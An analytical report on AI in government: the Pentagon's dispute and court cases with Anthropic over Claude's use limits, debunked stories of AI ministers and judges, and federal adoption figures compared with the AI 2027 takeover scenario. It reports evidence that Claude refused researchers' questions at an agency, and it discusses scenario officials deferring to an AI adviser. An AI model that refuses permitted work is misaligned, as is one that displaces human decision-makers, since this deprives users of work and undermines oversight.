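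In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on a later court opinion. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused the day before. In March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered it removed within 180 days.

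Nobody has shown that the refusal prevented any strike. The war began the day after the deadline, and Claude stayed in Maven while the department looked for a replacement. The department wanted a contract that would allow both of the forbidden uses, but nobody has shown that it had ordered Claude to do either.

The department's worry about refusals had some basis. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and officials feared that people could die if it refused during an operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that Anthropic later resolved such problems. It adds that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of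 Claude after deployment.

The case against Anthropic is also democratic, because voters can punish a government for how it fights a war but can't vote out a company's executives. Hegseth asked only for lawful uses, so an AI that followed the law and nothing else might have accepted his terms. Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and as Claude's maker it is well placed to judge that. It also objected to domestic surveillance on principle, because it considers such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

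Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of the government's two designations and found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record justifying the government's actions "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions make no legal difference. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

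Anthropic can refuse on behalf of every copy of Claude, while Xu could refuse only for the one army he commanded. But the department can replace Anthropic, much as the Chinese government replaced Xu, though more slowly. The financial penalty may also make the next supplier more willing to comply.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and Morse thought in late November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The outcome also matters for law-following AI. The majority accepted the fear that Anthropic might stop Claude from performing functions that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary" (opinion quoted in Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). If a company trained its model to refuse an order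 that it considered illegal, and the department's lawyers considered the order legal, the department could try to call that refusal a supply-chain risk.

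## Reports of AI-run government that were exaggerated or false

Several of the most famous stories about AI in government concern software that made no decisions or had not been built. Claude, by contrast, was doing real work for the American military when the government and Anthropic fell out over it. Newspapers, law firms and academics have repeated the false stories, sometimes long after public corrections. The stories make AI-run states seem closer than they are, and they may lead people who spot the errors to dismiss the real cases too.

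### Albania's minister without a ministry

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented his new cabinet. *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reported that Albania had become the first country to appoint a minister created entirely by AI. The minister, called Diella, would oversee all public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) that Diella would prevent corruption by "independently and objectively assessing each submission".

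The president's decrees did not create an AI minister. They made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Diella was not on the list of 16 cabinet members that the president approved on 15 September. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. When journalists asked the president whether the arrangement was constitutional, he stopped short of calling it a ministerial post, Newsday (2025) reported.

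Diella had worked since January 2025 as the assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The seal probably shows only that a document came from the website, not that Diella was used to decide anything. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, relaying a New York Times report, credits the service with replacing a system in which people bribed officials to get documents faster.

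A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and an IT specialist told DW it was "just a chatbot". A year later, in September 2026, the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project for tenders was still in development. Officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

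Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. The Court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It described Diella as a data-processing platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the Court also said a public body that uses AI keeps its legal powers and remains responsible for the results. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

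Broadcasters drew nearly opposite conclusions from this ruling. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella* (2026) reported that Diella's appointment remained in force, while Klan Kosova's *Kushtetuesja nuk e njeh ministren “Diella”, por rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së* reported that the Court did not recognise Diella as a minister. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* was more careful, explaining that the Court had never decided whether the arrangement was constitutional, because it found that it had no jurisdiction.

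Albanian media continued to call Diella a minister even after the Constitutional Court's correction. On 17 November, eight days after the Court published its reasons, Albania's public broadcaster used "Minister Diella" in the headline of a report on centralised procurement by Kalemi (2026), *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The same day, Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026) reported Rama's claim that everything now passes through Diella. That could mean that Diella ranks the bids, or only that companies upload them to a page showing its picture.

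### The criminal case around Diella's makers

Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In December 2025 the agency's director and her deputy were placed under house arrest. Tirana Times reports that anti-corruption prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's contracts. Twelve tenders are under investigation, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. The authorities have since frozen more than €40 million in assets. No court has convicted anyone, and the suspect contracts do not include Diella's development, according to *OCCRP*, an Albanian news site's summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

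Some reports turned this into a story about a corrupt AI. Watson's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin «Diella» muss vor Gericht* ("Albania's AI minister 'Diella' must go to court") describes the "allegedly corrupt AI minister" diverting €5 to €10 million. Diella could not have done that, because it was a chatbot with no part in awarding contracts. The article also mentions a lawsuit by Anila Bisha, the actress who gave Diella its face and voice, over the government's continued use of them. The government rejects her claims.

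In December 2025, Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's parliament, said at a meeting attended by Vladimir Putin that an AI minister in an EU country had been caught stealing. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) explains that a satirical Croatian website had made up the story about Albania's AI minister, and that Albania isn't in the EU.

The real case raises the question of whether an AI that assessed bids could have stopped this kind of corruption. In August 2025, a month before Diella's promotion, men in a vehicle with a police siren seized a technology entrepreneur. He later said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect the group that profited from the tenders organised the kidnapping.

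Suppose five companies want a contract and threats scare off four of them. An AI that compares bids fairly will still recommend the only company left. To prevent this, the AI would have to detect that competitors keep dropping out, and someone outside the agency would have to act on the warning. A legal scholar at King's College London told the New York Times that the people who run the system could also tamper with it, though nobody has shown that this happened.

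### Estonia's robot judge

In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia's Ministry of Justice wanted a "robot judge" for small claims. The World Economic Forum spread the story in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* said the system would decide disputes under €7,000 and the losing side could appeal to a human judge, but did mention that the project was in its infancy.

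The ministry published a denial, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, almost three years later, on 16 February 2022. It called the Wired article misleading and wrote that the Estonian public sector had no such project "or even an ambition". It was using machine learning for two much smaller jobs, transcribing hearings and removing names from published judgments. But the same statement describes a plan to automate a simple procedure for collecting debts, so the original story may have exaggerated a real plan.

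The correction reached some specialists, such as the Baltic law firm Ellex, whose *Robot judge* states that no AI judges are in use in Estonia. Other writers missed it. Savage Minds' 2026 essay *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* still lists AI-assisted judges for small claims among Estonia's achievements. Ramadhan and Setiawati, in *Artificial Intelegent pada Sistem Peradilan*, present the robot judge as a case study and set out to analyse whether its use in Estonian courts is legal.

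Three years was probably too long to wait before denying the story. By then it had been repeated in articles that cited each other, and the denial was only a short notice on a ministry's website. The denial was also less interesting than the claim, and people who had read the original had no particular reason to check it again.

### Candidates who promised to follow a machine

News reports have also described AI systems running for office in Tama, Japan; Brighton, England; and Cheyenne, Wyoming, but the legal candidate in each case was a human.

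| Election | Candidate | AI's advertised role | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, April 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | Guide the city's policy | 4,013, third of three |
| Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, July 2024 | Steve Endacott | Talk to voters as "AI Steve" and gather their views | 179, last |
| Mayor of Cheyenne, August 2024 primary | Victor Miller | Make the mayor's decisions as "VIC" | 327 of about 11,000 |

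Miller's promise came closest to an AI-run office. He said he would carry out whatever VIC, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, decided. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a person eligible to vote could stand for office, and OpenAI shut down Miller's access because it did not allow its tools to be used for political campaigning. A company could therefore have removed the mayor's decision-maker without consulting voters, although Miller found another way to run his chatbot.

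If Miller had won and signed everything VIC produced, AI would have been running his office by this report's definition. No law would have bound him to his promise, so he could have stopped at any time. The low vote counts are weak evidence of whether people would accept government by AI, because unknown candidates without a major party usually lose badly, whatever they promise.

### The prime minister ChatGPT is said to have chosen

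In September 2025, young protesters in Nepal brought down the government after a deadly crackdown. On 12 September the president appointed Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, as interim prime minister (OPB, *Nepal appoints a former chief justice as interim prime minister*, 2025). In a popular version of the story, ChatGPT chose her. In Mad Cornish Projectionist's *"Zoomer revolution" in Nepal*, for example, the protesters ask ChatGPT to find the worthiest candidate, it picks Karki, and she gets the job.

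Part of this may well be true. According to a Times article reposted by the forum user maniacalmanicmania, members of an online group called Youths Against Corruption asked ChatGPT for possible leaders. Its list included an engineer, a former education minister, Karki, and Balen Shah, a rapper who was mayor of Kathmandu. The Morning Telegraph adds that ChatGPT favoured Karki for the transition and suggested Shah for the longer term.

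Several groups of people then had to agree. Thousands of users backed Karki in polls on the chat platform Discord, citing her record as a judge in corruption cases, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Independent's *Country picks its new prime minister via Discord amid social media ban* (2025) reports that the president and the head of the army were among those who settled on her appointment. ChatGPT advised some of the people who took part in the first stage, and nobody knows whether Karki would have won their support without it, but she was already well known as a former chief justice with a reputation for fighting corruption.

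Still, whoever draws up a list can influence a decision without making it. If the protesters debated only the names ChatGPT gave them, a good candidate it left out would have had little chance. The discussion logs could show whether people added names of their own, which would be a better guide to ChatGPT's influence than the fact that its suggestion won.

### How "within two years" became "by 2026"

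A web page about the United Arab Emirates shows how an accurate report can give a false impression. On 10 August 2026 the Indian news site NewKerala published an agency report, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The report said that more than 100 federal officials had attended a workshop on the country's plan to convert half of its government operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years.

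But search engines and social networks display a shorter title for the page, "UAE Agentic AI: 50% Government Ops by 2026". Someone who sees only that title would think that agents will be doing half of the government's work by the end of 2026. The real deadline is April 2028, sixteen months later, and by late November 2026 the federal government had little to show beyond assistants for its own staff.

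The shorter title leaves out the workshop, the word "aiming" and the official principle that people lead while AI helps. Saving space can explain those omissions but not the wrong year, because "2028" is no longer than "2026". Perhaps someone confused the announcement year with the deadline year. The correct text can also mislead slightly, because a reader who counts two years from August will expect the result four months after it is due.

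### The same mistakes, and who gains from them

Reporters and readers assumed that Diella's title gave it real power, and they treated the UAE's target as nearly achieved. In Nepal, they credited a chatbot with making a decision when it had only given advice. Reports about Estonia's "robot judge" described a vague plan as a working system. Reports could also exaggerate a real trial, such as Britain's test of Consult on a few public consultations.

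Prime Minister Rama gained most from Diella. His country wants to join the EU, and he could present himself as tough on corruption before the software had assessed a single bid. Artan Fuga, a communications professor, told DW that Diella also distracted people from the disputed election, because the opposition spent its time debating an avatar. Fortune (2025) reported that opposition politicians suspected Diella was a way to hide corruption. The exaggeration was useful to them too, because an unconstitutional robot minister is easier to attack than a website.

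Others gain in smaller ways. News sites get readers, candidates get free publicity, technology companies look indispensable, and law firms find new questions to advise on. In December 2025, McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) still described Diella's post as a "cabinet-level government position", and its subtitle mentioned legal implications. People who warn about AI also gain, because a minister with a face and a name makes their scenarios easier to picture.

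The most serious benefit of such reports goes to officials who want power without blame. If the public believes that an AI awards contracts, a losing bidder may not think to ask who chose the data, wrote the criteria or can change the result. In Albania, the decrees put Rama in charge of the system that was supposed to take politics out of tenders. Belief in the AI minister therefore hides the fact that a person still holds power, whereas in the scenarios of AI-run states officials keep their titles after losing their power.

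### Four questions for the next headline

Readers can sort most claims of AI-run government by asking who signs the decisions, who can reverse them, what share of cases the AI handles, and who measured that share.

| Claim | Who signs? | Who can reverse it? | What share? | Who measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella awards contracts | The responsible officials | Officials and courts | None shown by September 2026 | Nobody |
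| A robot judge decides Estonian claims | A human judge | A higher court | None | The ministry denied that the project existed |
| ChatGPT chose Nepal's leader | The president | People with political power | One decision, on which it advised some protesters | Nobody |
| Agents run half of the UAE's government | Depends on the service | Mostly the government itself | Unknown; half is the target | The government reports its own results |
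| Software handles Estonian payment orders | Nobody signs the documents it generates | The debtor can object | About half of civil cases go through the procedure | The ministry |

The first question exposes empty titles, but people in an AI-run state might still sign everything, so the second should include how often anyone reverses a decision. The third should cover whether the share is of services or cases, and whether the AI decided them or only helped. A figure from the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it is less trustworthy than one from an auditor who could have published a less favorable number.

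The last row of the table describes the procedure the Estonian ministry mentioned when it denied reports of a robot judge. A creditor asks the court to order a debtor to pay, and the case needs a normal hearing only if the debtor objects. In 2022 court officials still ran the procedure, but their system already generated and sent all the documents, and the ministry thought the procedure could become fully automatic. Creditors filed 45,566 such requests in 2020, according to the law firm NJORD, or about 180 every working day.

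The payment-order procedure requires little judgement, so automating it would not make Estonia an AI-run state. But a debtor who misses or doesn't understand the letter can end up with a binding order that no judge has considered. This software matters more to her than Diella does, but she is much less likely to read about it, because newspapers rarely have reason to mention a system that has no avatar or speeches to report. A search for "AI" could also miss it, since ordinary software can handle most of the procedure.

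## Measured government uptake since 2023 against the scenarios' dates

Governments that publish figures on their use of AI mostly count systems rather than decisions. A procedure like Estonia's, which produces thousands of binding orders a year, would count the same as a tool for searching a ministry's library. These counts are still the best record of how quickly governments have taken up AI, and AI 2027 is specific enough about government to be compared with them.

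### The scenario's dates, moved to fit events

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' AI 2027 scenario, senior officials get access to Agent-5 in December 2027. It becomes a trusted adviser to most of them "within a few months", or by about March 2028, and by mid-2028 they almost always accept its recommendations.

Those dates now look early even to the scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project. Its first check, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A later update raised the estimate to roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures used and how they are averaged.

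To adjust one of the scenario's dates for slower progress, one can count the months to it from April 2025, when the scenario came out, and divide by the actual pace as a fraction of the scenario's. One of its authors also counts from that month in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts. December 2027 is 32 months after April 2025, which becomes about 36 months at 90% of the scenario's pace and about 46 at 70%.

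| Step in AI 2027 | Scenario's date | At 90% of the pace | At 70% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials get access | December 2027 | Spring 2028 | Early 2029 |
| Most of them trust its advice | About March 2028 | Summer 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| They almost always accept its recommendations | Mid-2028 | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2029 |

Even the last column assumes that AI keeps advancing at its present rate. When the AI Futures Project did a similar calculation at 65%, the scenario's date for superintelligence moved from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moved it to mid-2030.

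None of these estimates measures what governments do. The project graded benchmark scores, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, AI companies' revenue and valuations, computing power, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Seven of its 15 graded predictions for 2025 were about computing power. The shifted dates therefore suggest only when something like Agent-5 might exist. Cabinet members could start relying on it much later.

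One of the scenario's predictions about government can already be compared with events. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the Department of Defense buys more from OpenBrain in late 2026. The forecasting company FutureSearch compares this with the $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. FutureSearch dates the prediction to early 2026, but the scenario's date is late 2026, so the contract came more than a year early. The contract doesn't show how many officers took the AI's advice.

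### 3,611 uses, of which 1,040 are running

American federal agencies must report their uses of AI every year to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares the three most recent of these reports, called use-case inventories.

| Inventory | Reported uses | Flagged as affecting people most | Share from the five largest contributors |
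|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | Not available | 65.5% |
| 2024 | About 2,130 | 351 (16.5%) | 51.7% |
| 2025 | About 3,600 | 445 (12.3%) | 52.5% |

The total tripled in the first year and rose by 69% in the second. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the second rise as 105% because it starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, which is probably an earlier count from before some agencies had reported. The government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) describes a version current on 16 December 2024, and later additions would explain the difference.

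More important is what agencies are supposed to list. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) covers uses still in development or on order, pilots, uses in operation, and uses that an agency has stopped since its last inventory. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the list from the government's own file, breaks down the 3,611 entries for 2025:

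- 1,479 were not yet in use.
- 440 were pilots.
- 1,040 were in operation.
- 314 had ended.

The remaining 338 entries apparently had no stage listed. So only 29% of the entries describe AI that an agency was definitely using in its normal work. An agency can double its total by listing planned uses, and a tool it abandons still counts for one more year.

Agencies also differ in what they count as an entry. According to Brookings, some listed the statistical programming languages R and Stata as uses of AI, sometimes more than once, and others left them out. Some listed the same tool separately for each office that had it. Government Executive counts 102 entries that use a version of Microsoft's Copilot. An agency that gives one chatbot to 50,000 people can report a single use, while an agency that tries the same chatbot in six small offices can report six.

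The uses are also more routine than the total suggests. The largest group in AI Analytics' breakdown is science, with 758 entries, and only 56 entries concern the processing of benefits. The five largest contributors for 2025 are the departments of energy, health, veterans affairs and justice, and NASA, most of whose AI work has little to do with decisions about citizens.

Reporting rules also affect NASA's count. NASA was not among the five agencies reporting the most AI uses in 2024, but it came second in 2025, with 425. Officials at NASA and the Department of Energy had told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that a clarification of what counts as research had reduced their 2024 totals. A different reading of the rules could therefore explain much of NASA's increase in 2025, though the agency may have adopted a great deal of AI that year.

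The inventories leave out the parts of government where AI 2027 expects AI to matter first. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to report, and other agencies can omit national security uses. Brookings notes that the inventories also exclude AI that the Department of Government Efficiency introduced.

### When AI is "the principal basis"

The flagged uses are the closest thing to a measure of delegation. In 2024 agencies had to flag AI that affected people's rights or safety if it could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration replaced this with a "high-impact" label for AI whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. That wording comes close to describing AI that effectively determines a decision, so one might read the 445 high-impact uses of 2025 as 445 kinds of decision that the government has more or less handed over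 to AI.

The "high-impact" label is an unreliable measure because agencies apply it inconsistently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed it from any use whose output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept it on uses while noting that their output was not the sole basis. Two offices in the Department of Justice listed what looks like the same tool, which predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, but only one of them called it high-impact. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, and according to Government Executive these include a system that summarises clinical data and a voice assistant for a call centre.

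The newer definition also makes it easier to miss tools that influence decisions without making them. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses across the two inventories. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a flag and 32 lost it, including nine that the Department of Justice uses in law enforcement. Tools that sort threats for FBI field offices were among those that lost it. Suppose such a tool ranks 200 threats and an agent has time to read the first twenty. The agent judges each of the twenty herself, so no decision rests principally on the tool's output, but the ranking determines which 180 threats nobody reads that day.

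Agencies are supposed to report how they test and monitor high-impact systems and how they handle appeals. Some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. The inventories therefore can't show whether people are able to overrule the AI or how often they do.

### Who has a chatbot and who uses it

Generative AI, which produces text and images, is closer to what the scenarios describe than a program that counts craters. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) covers 11 agencies. Their total reported uses of AI rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative uses rose almost ninefold, from 32 to 282.

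However, 84 of the 282 were only proposals with a stated purpose, and agencies were still buying or building another 75. At most 123 had reached testing, and some of those had already ended. About 61% of the generative uses supported the agencies' internal work, such as improving written communications, finding information and tracking programmes. The ninefold rise also started from only 32 uses, so even a tenth as many new ones would have meant growth of 78%.

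Staff access to AI has grown faster than the inventories can show. The State Department has its own chatbot, and the government runs a shared platform called USAi. In September 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services offered ChatGPT to its whole staff. The largest expansion came in December 2025, when the Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil platform to about three million military, civilian and contract personnel, a group larger than the entire civilian federal workforce.

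But a department can give staff access by doing little more than buying licences and sending a link. If all 50,000 staff have a chatbot and 500 open it in a given week, access is 100% and weekly use is 1%. Neither figure shows whether staff used it to shorten an email or to choose which grant to cancel.

The AI 2027 scenario depends on a much smaller group. About 1,300 presidential appointees need the Senate's approval, and Congress has 535 voting members. With the most senior commanders, that makes perhaps 2,000 people, equal to about 0.1% of the civilian workforce. They could all come to rely on an AI adviser without visibly changing any of the published series. A short, anonymous annual survey of these people would test the scenario better than the federal inventory does.

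### Britain's survey and its Copilot trials

Britain's figures count organisations that use AI rather than individual uses. The National Audit Office surveyed government departments and public bodies in autumn 2023 and published the results in March 2024. Of the 87 that answered, 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, and about 70% were piloting or planning uses. A body with one experimental tool counts the same as one that relies on AI for every case, so a country could reach 100% on this measure while officials still made nearly every decision. The survey also predates most trials of chatbots in government offices.

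The largest of those trials gave Microsoft Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, under 4% of the civil service, in the last three months of 2024. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would be about two working weeks a year, but this is their own estimate. The business department ran a smaller evaluation in the same months and found no good evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. Both trials covered drafting, searching and summarising, and they provide very little evidence about whether officials changed their decisions.

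There is less to report for 2026. The government had already dropped its Redbox chatbot, and Consult was still in limited testing in September.

International figures are weaker still. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which the OECD published in 2025, reviews 200 examples of AI in 11 areas of government. It finds more of them in public services, justice and civic participation than in policy evaluation. The OECD collected these examples rather than surveying a representative sample of offices, so they show what governments have tried but can't be used to calculate the share of offices that use AI.

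### What has a number and what doesn't

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have access to a chatbot | About 3 million people through the Pentagon's platform; no total for civilian agencies | 20,000 in the 2024 Copilot trial; no current total |
| Staff use it regularly | Not measured across government | Not measured across government |
| Senior officials rely on it for advice | Not measured | Not measured |
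| AI drafts documents | Share not measured; 282 generative uses at 11 agencies in 2024, most of them not yet built | Share not measured |
| AI decides subject to approval | Not measured; the 445 high-impact uses are the nearest figure | Not measured |
| AI decides and acts alone | Not measured | Not measured |

Rows further down the table matter more to an AI-run state but have been counted less, partly because access is easy to count. A supplier knows how many licences it has sold, but finding out who really decided individual cases would require examining them.

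AI is most likely to reach the last row through agents. PYMNTS reports that more than half of federal agencies plan to try them and that fewer than a third have a documented procedure for switching them off, but it doesn't name the study behind these figures. Planning a pilot is also far short of having agents settle claims. The United Arab Emirates has set a target for agents, but it hasn't published the share of decisions made by AI either.

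### One threshold and six dates

Forecasters could still try to extend the American figures into the future. Suppose the federal government would be handing AI most of its decisions about individuals once it had ten times as many high-impact uses as in 2025, or 4,450. The threshold is invented. If the number of uses multiplies by *g* every year, a tenfold rise takes

ln 10 / ln *g*

years. With *g* = 2, for example, that is about 3.3 years. The table starts from the end of 2025 and takes *g* from six different series.

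| Series that supplies the growth rate | Yearly growth factor | Date of the tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Generative uses at 11 agencies, 2023 to 2024 | 8.8 | January 2027 |
| All uses, 2023 to 2024 | 3.0 | February 2028 |
| All uses, 2024 to 2025, from the lower 2024 total | 2.06 | March 2029 |
| All uses, 2024 to 2025, from the higher 2024 total | 1.69 | May 2030 |
| Flagged uses, 2024 to 2025, adjusted for the new definition | 1.43 | May 2032 |
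| Flagged uses, 2024 to 2025, as reported | 1.27 | September 2035 |

The answers are almost nine years apart, although every growth rate comes from official American figures. The third and fourth rows use the same year and the same final total, and they differ by 14 months only because they use different counts for 2024.

The adjustment in the fifth row uses the entries that Brookings matched. Of these, 207 had a flag in 2024 and 183 had one in 2025: 175 that kept it and eight that gained it. If all 351 flagged uses from 2024 had shrunk in the same proportion, there would have been about 310 under the new definition, and the rise to 445 would be 43% rather than 27%. This is probably the least bad row, because it counts roughly the right kind of use and compares the two years under the same definition. But it still relies on one year of growth and on labels that two offices in the same department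 can't agree on.

The dates in the second and third rows closely bracket the shifted dates for senior officials' access to Agent-5, but the match comes from the invented threshold. Showing only those two rows could therefore misleadingly appear to confirm AI 2027. If the government needed twenty times as many uses instead of ten, the same rows would give September 2028 and February 2030.

Steady growth is a doubtful assumption. The yearly growth factor for all uses fell from 3.0 to 1.69, as we would expect once agencies had listed the tools they already had. It could rise again if AI agents made adoption much easier.

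Money and rules also limit how quickly a federal agency can act. Brookings reports that federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year. An agency that wants money for a new AI system in December 2027 would have had to start planning in about April 2026 and guess what AI could do twenty months later. If it then wants to collect public feedback on how well the system works, approval can take another six to nine months. Between the start of 2025 and March 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

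Agencies can avoid some of this by buying from companies. Contractors helped develop 72% of the systems in full use for which the inventory records a developer. A chatbot provided under an existing contract also needs no new budget, which is probably why access to chatbots has spread much faster than anything else in the record.

### Firms, and a consultancy's forecast for 2028

Companies also seem to have taken up AI quickly, but how they compare with government again depends on what is counted. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023 and about 9% in mid-2025. Late in 2025 the bureau broadened its question from producing goods and services to any business function, and the share rose to about 17%. The survey counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI. By that standard, the large federal agencies were already ahead of business in 2023, when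 all 13 reported at least one use.

Spending on AI has kept up with AI 2027's predictions better than most other measures have. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted for its leading company. Much of that revenue came from private subscribers and businesses, so it doesn't show that governments were adopting AI as fast as the scenario predicted.

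The boldest forecast about governments comes from Gartner, which sells technology research and advice. It predicts that at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions by 2028, ITWeb reports. That could happen on the scenario's schedule without producing an AI-run state, because Gartner is counting governments, however few decisions each one automates. The forecast would be correct if 160 of 200 governments each had one agent that renewed fishing licences.

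Gartner also surveyed 138 people in government organisations in 2025. The results ITWeb reports cover obstacles and reasons to invest. Of the respondents, 41% cited separate departmental strategies as an obstacle and 31% cited old computer systems. These answers don't support the 80% figure and, if anything, suggest delay. South Africa, where ITWeb is based, had no agents working at scale and did not expect to start carrying out its national AI policy until 2027.

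In a second forecast, Gartner predicts that by 2029, 70% of government agencies will require explanations and human involvement for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. The two forecasts are compatible if officials approve what agents propose. But Gartner describes the human involvement as authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases, so an agent could refuse an ordinary application without any official looking at it unless the applicant appealed.

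## Whether slow uptake so far counts against the scenarios

Governments have given their staff access to AI quickly but, as far as anyone has measured, have handed over few important decisions. This doesn't count against scenarios of AI-run states in general, because even the fast scenario has very little handed over by now. AI 2027 has most senior officials getting access to Agent-5 only in December 2027.

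Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI will take over government within a few years (the fast view) and that change will be slow (the slow view). She expects low uptake in 2026 with 90% probability if the fast view is right and 95% if the slow view is. If uptake that year is low, she should lower her probability for the fast view from 50% to about 49%. Suppose she also gives uptake a 10% chance of still being that low at the end of 2030 on the fast view, and a 90% chance on the slow view. If it is, she should lower the fast view from 50% to 10%. These numbers are invented, but most of the evidence that could separate the two views has yet to arrive. Until it does, the dispute is mainly about whether there are good reasons for uptake to stay slow.

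### Forty years of electric motors

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known reasons to expect slow change. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In their account, researchers first invent a method, and companies turn it into products. People then start using the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, so faster research does little to speed up the later stages.

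A welfare agency might need five years to introduce a new system for deciding claims: one to write the software, one for purchasing and security checks, one to test the system on a full year of claims, and two to retrain staff and change the law. If AI wrote the software overnight, the agency would still need four years. In general, if AI can't speed up the steps that take a share *s* of the original time, the whole project can go at most 1/*s* times as fast. Here *s* is 0.8, so the limit is 1.25 times.

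Some historical evidence points to slow adoption. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most use decades-old statistical techniques. Institutions have reason to be careful, since a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

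Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that uptake should be measured by use, not access. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The supplier had removed the need to pick a model from a menu, and users had not needed to learn anything or change their habits. This suggests that removing some of the barriers is much easier than rebuilding a factory.

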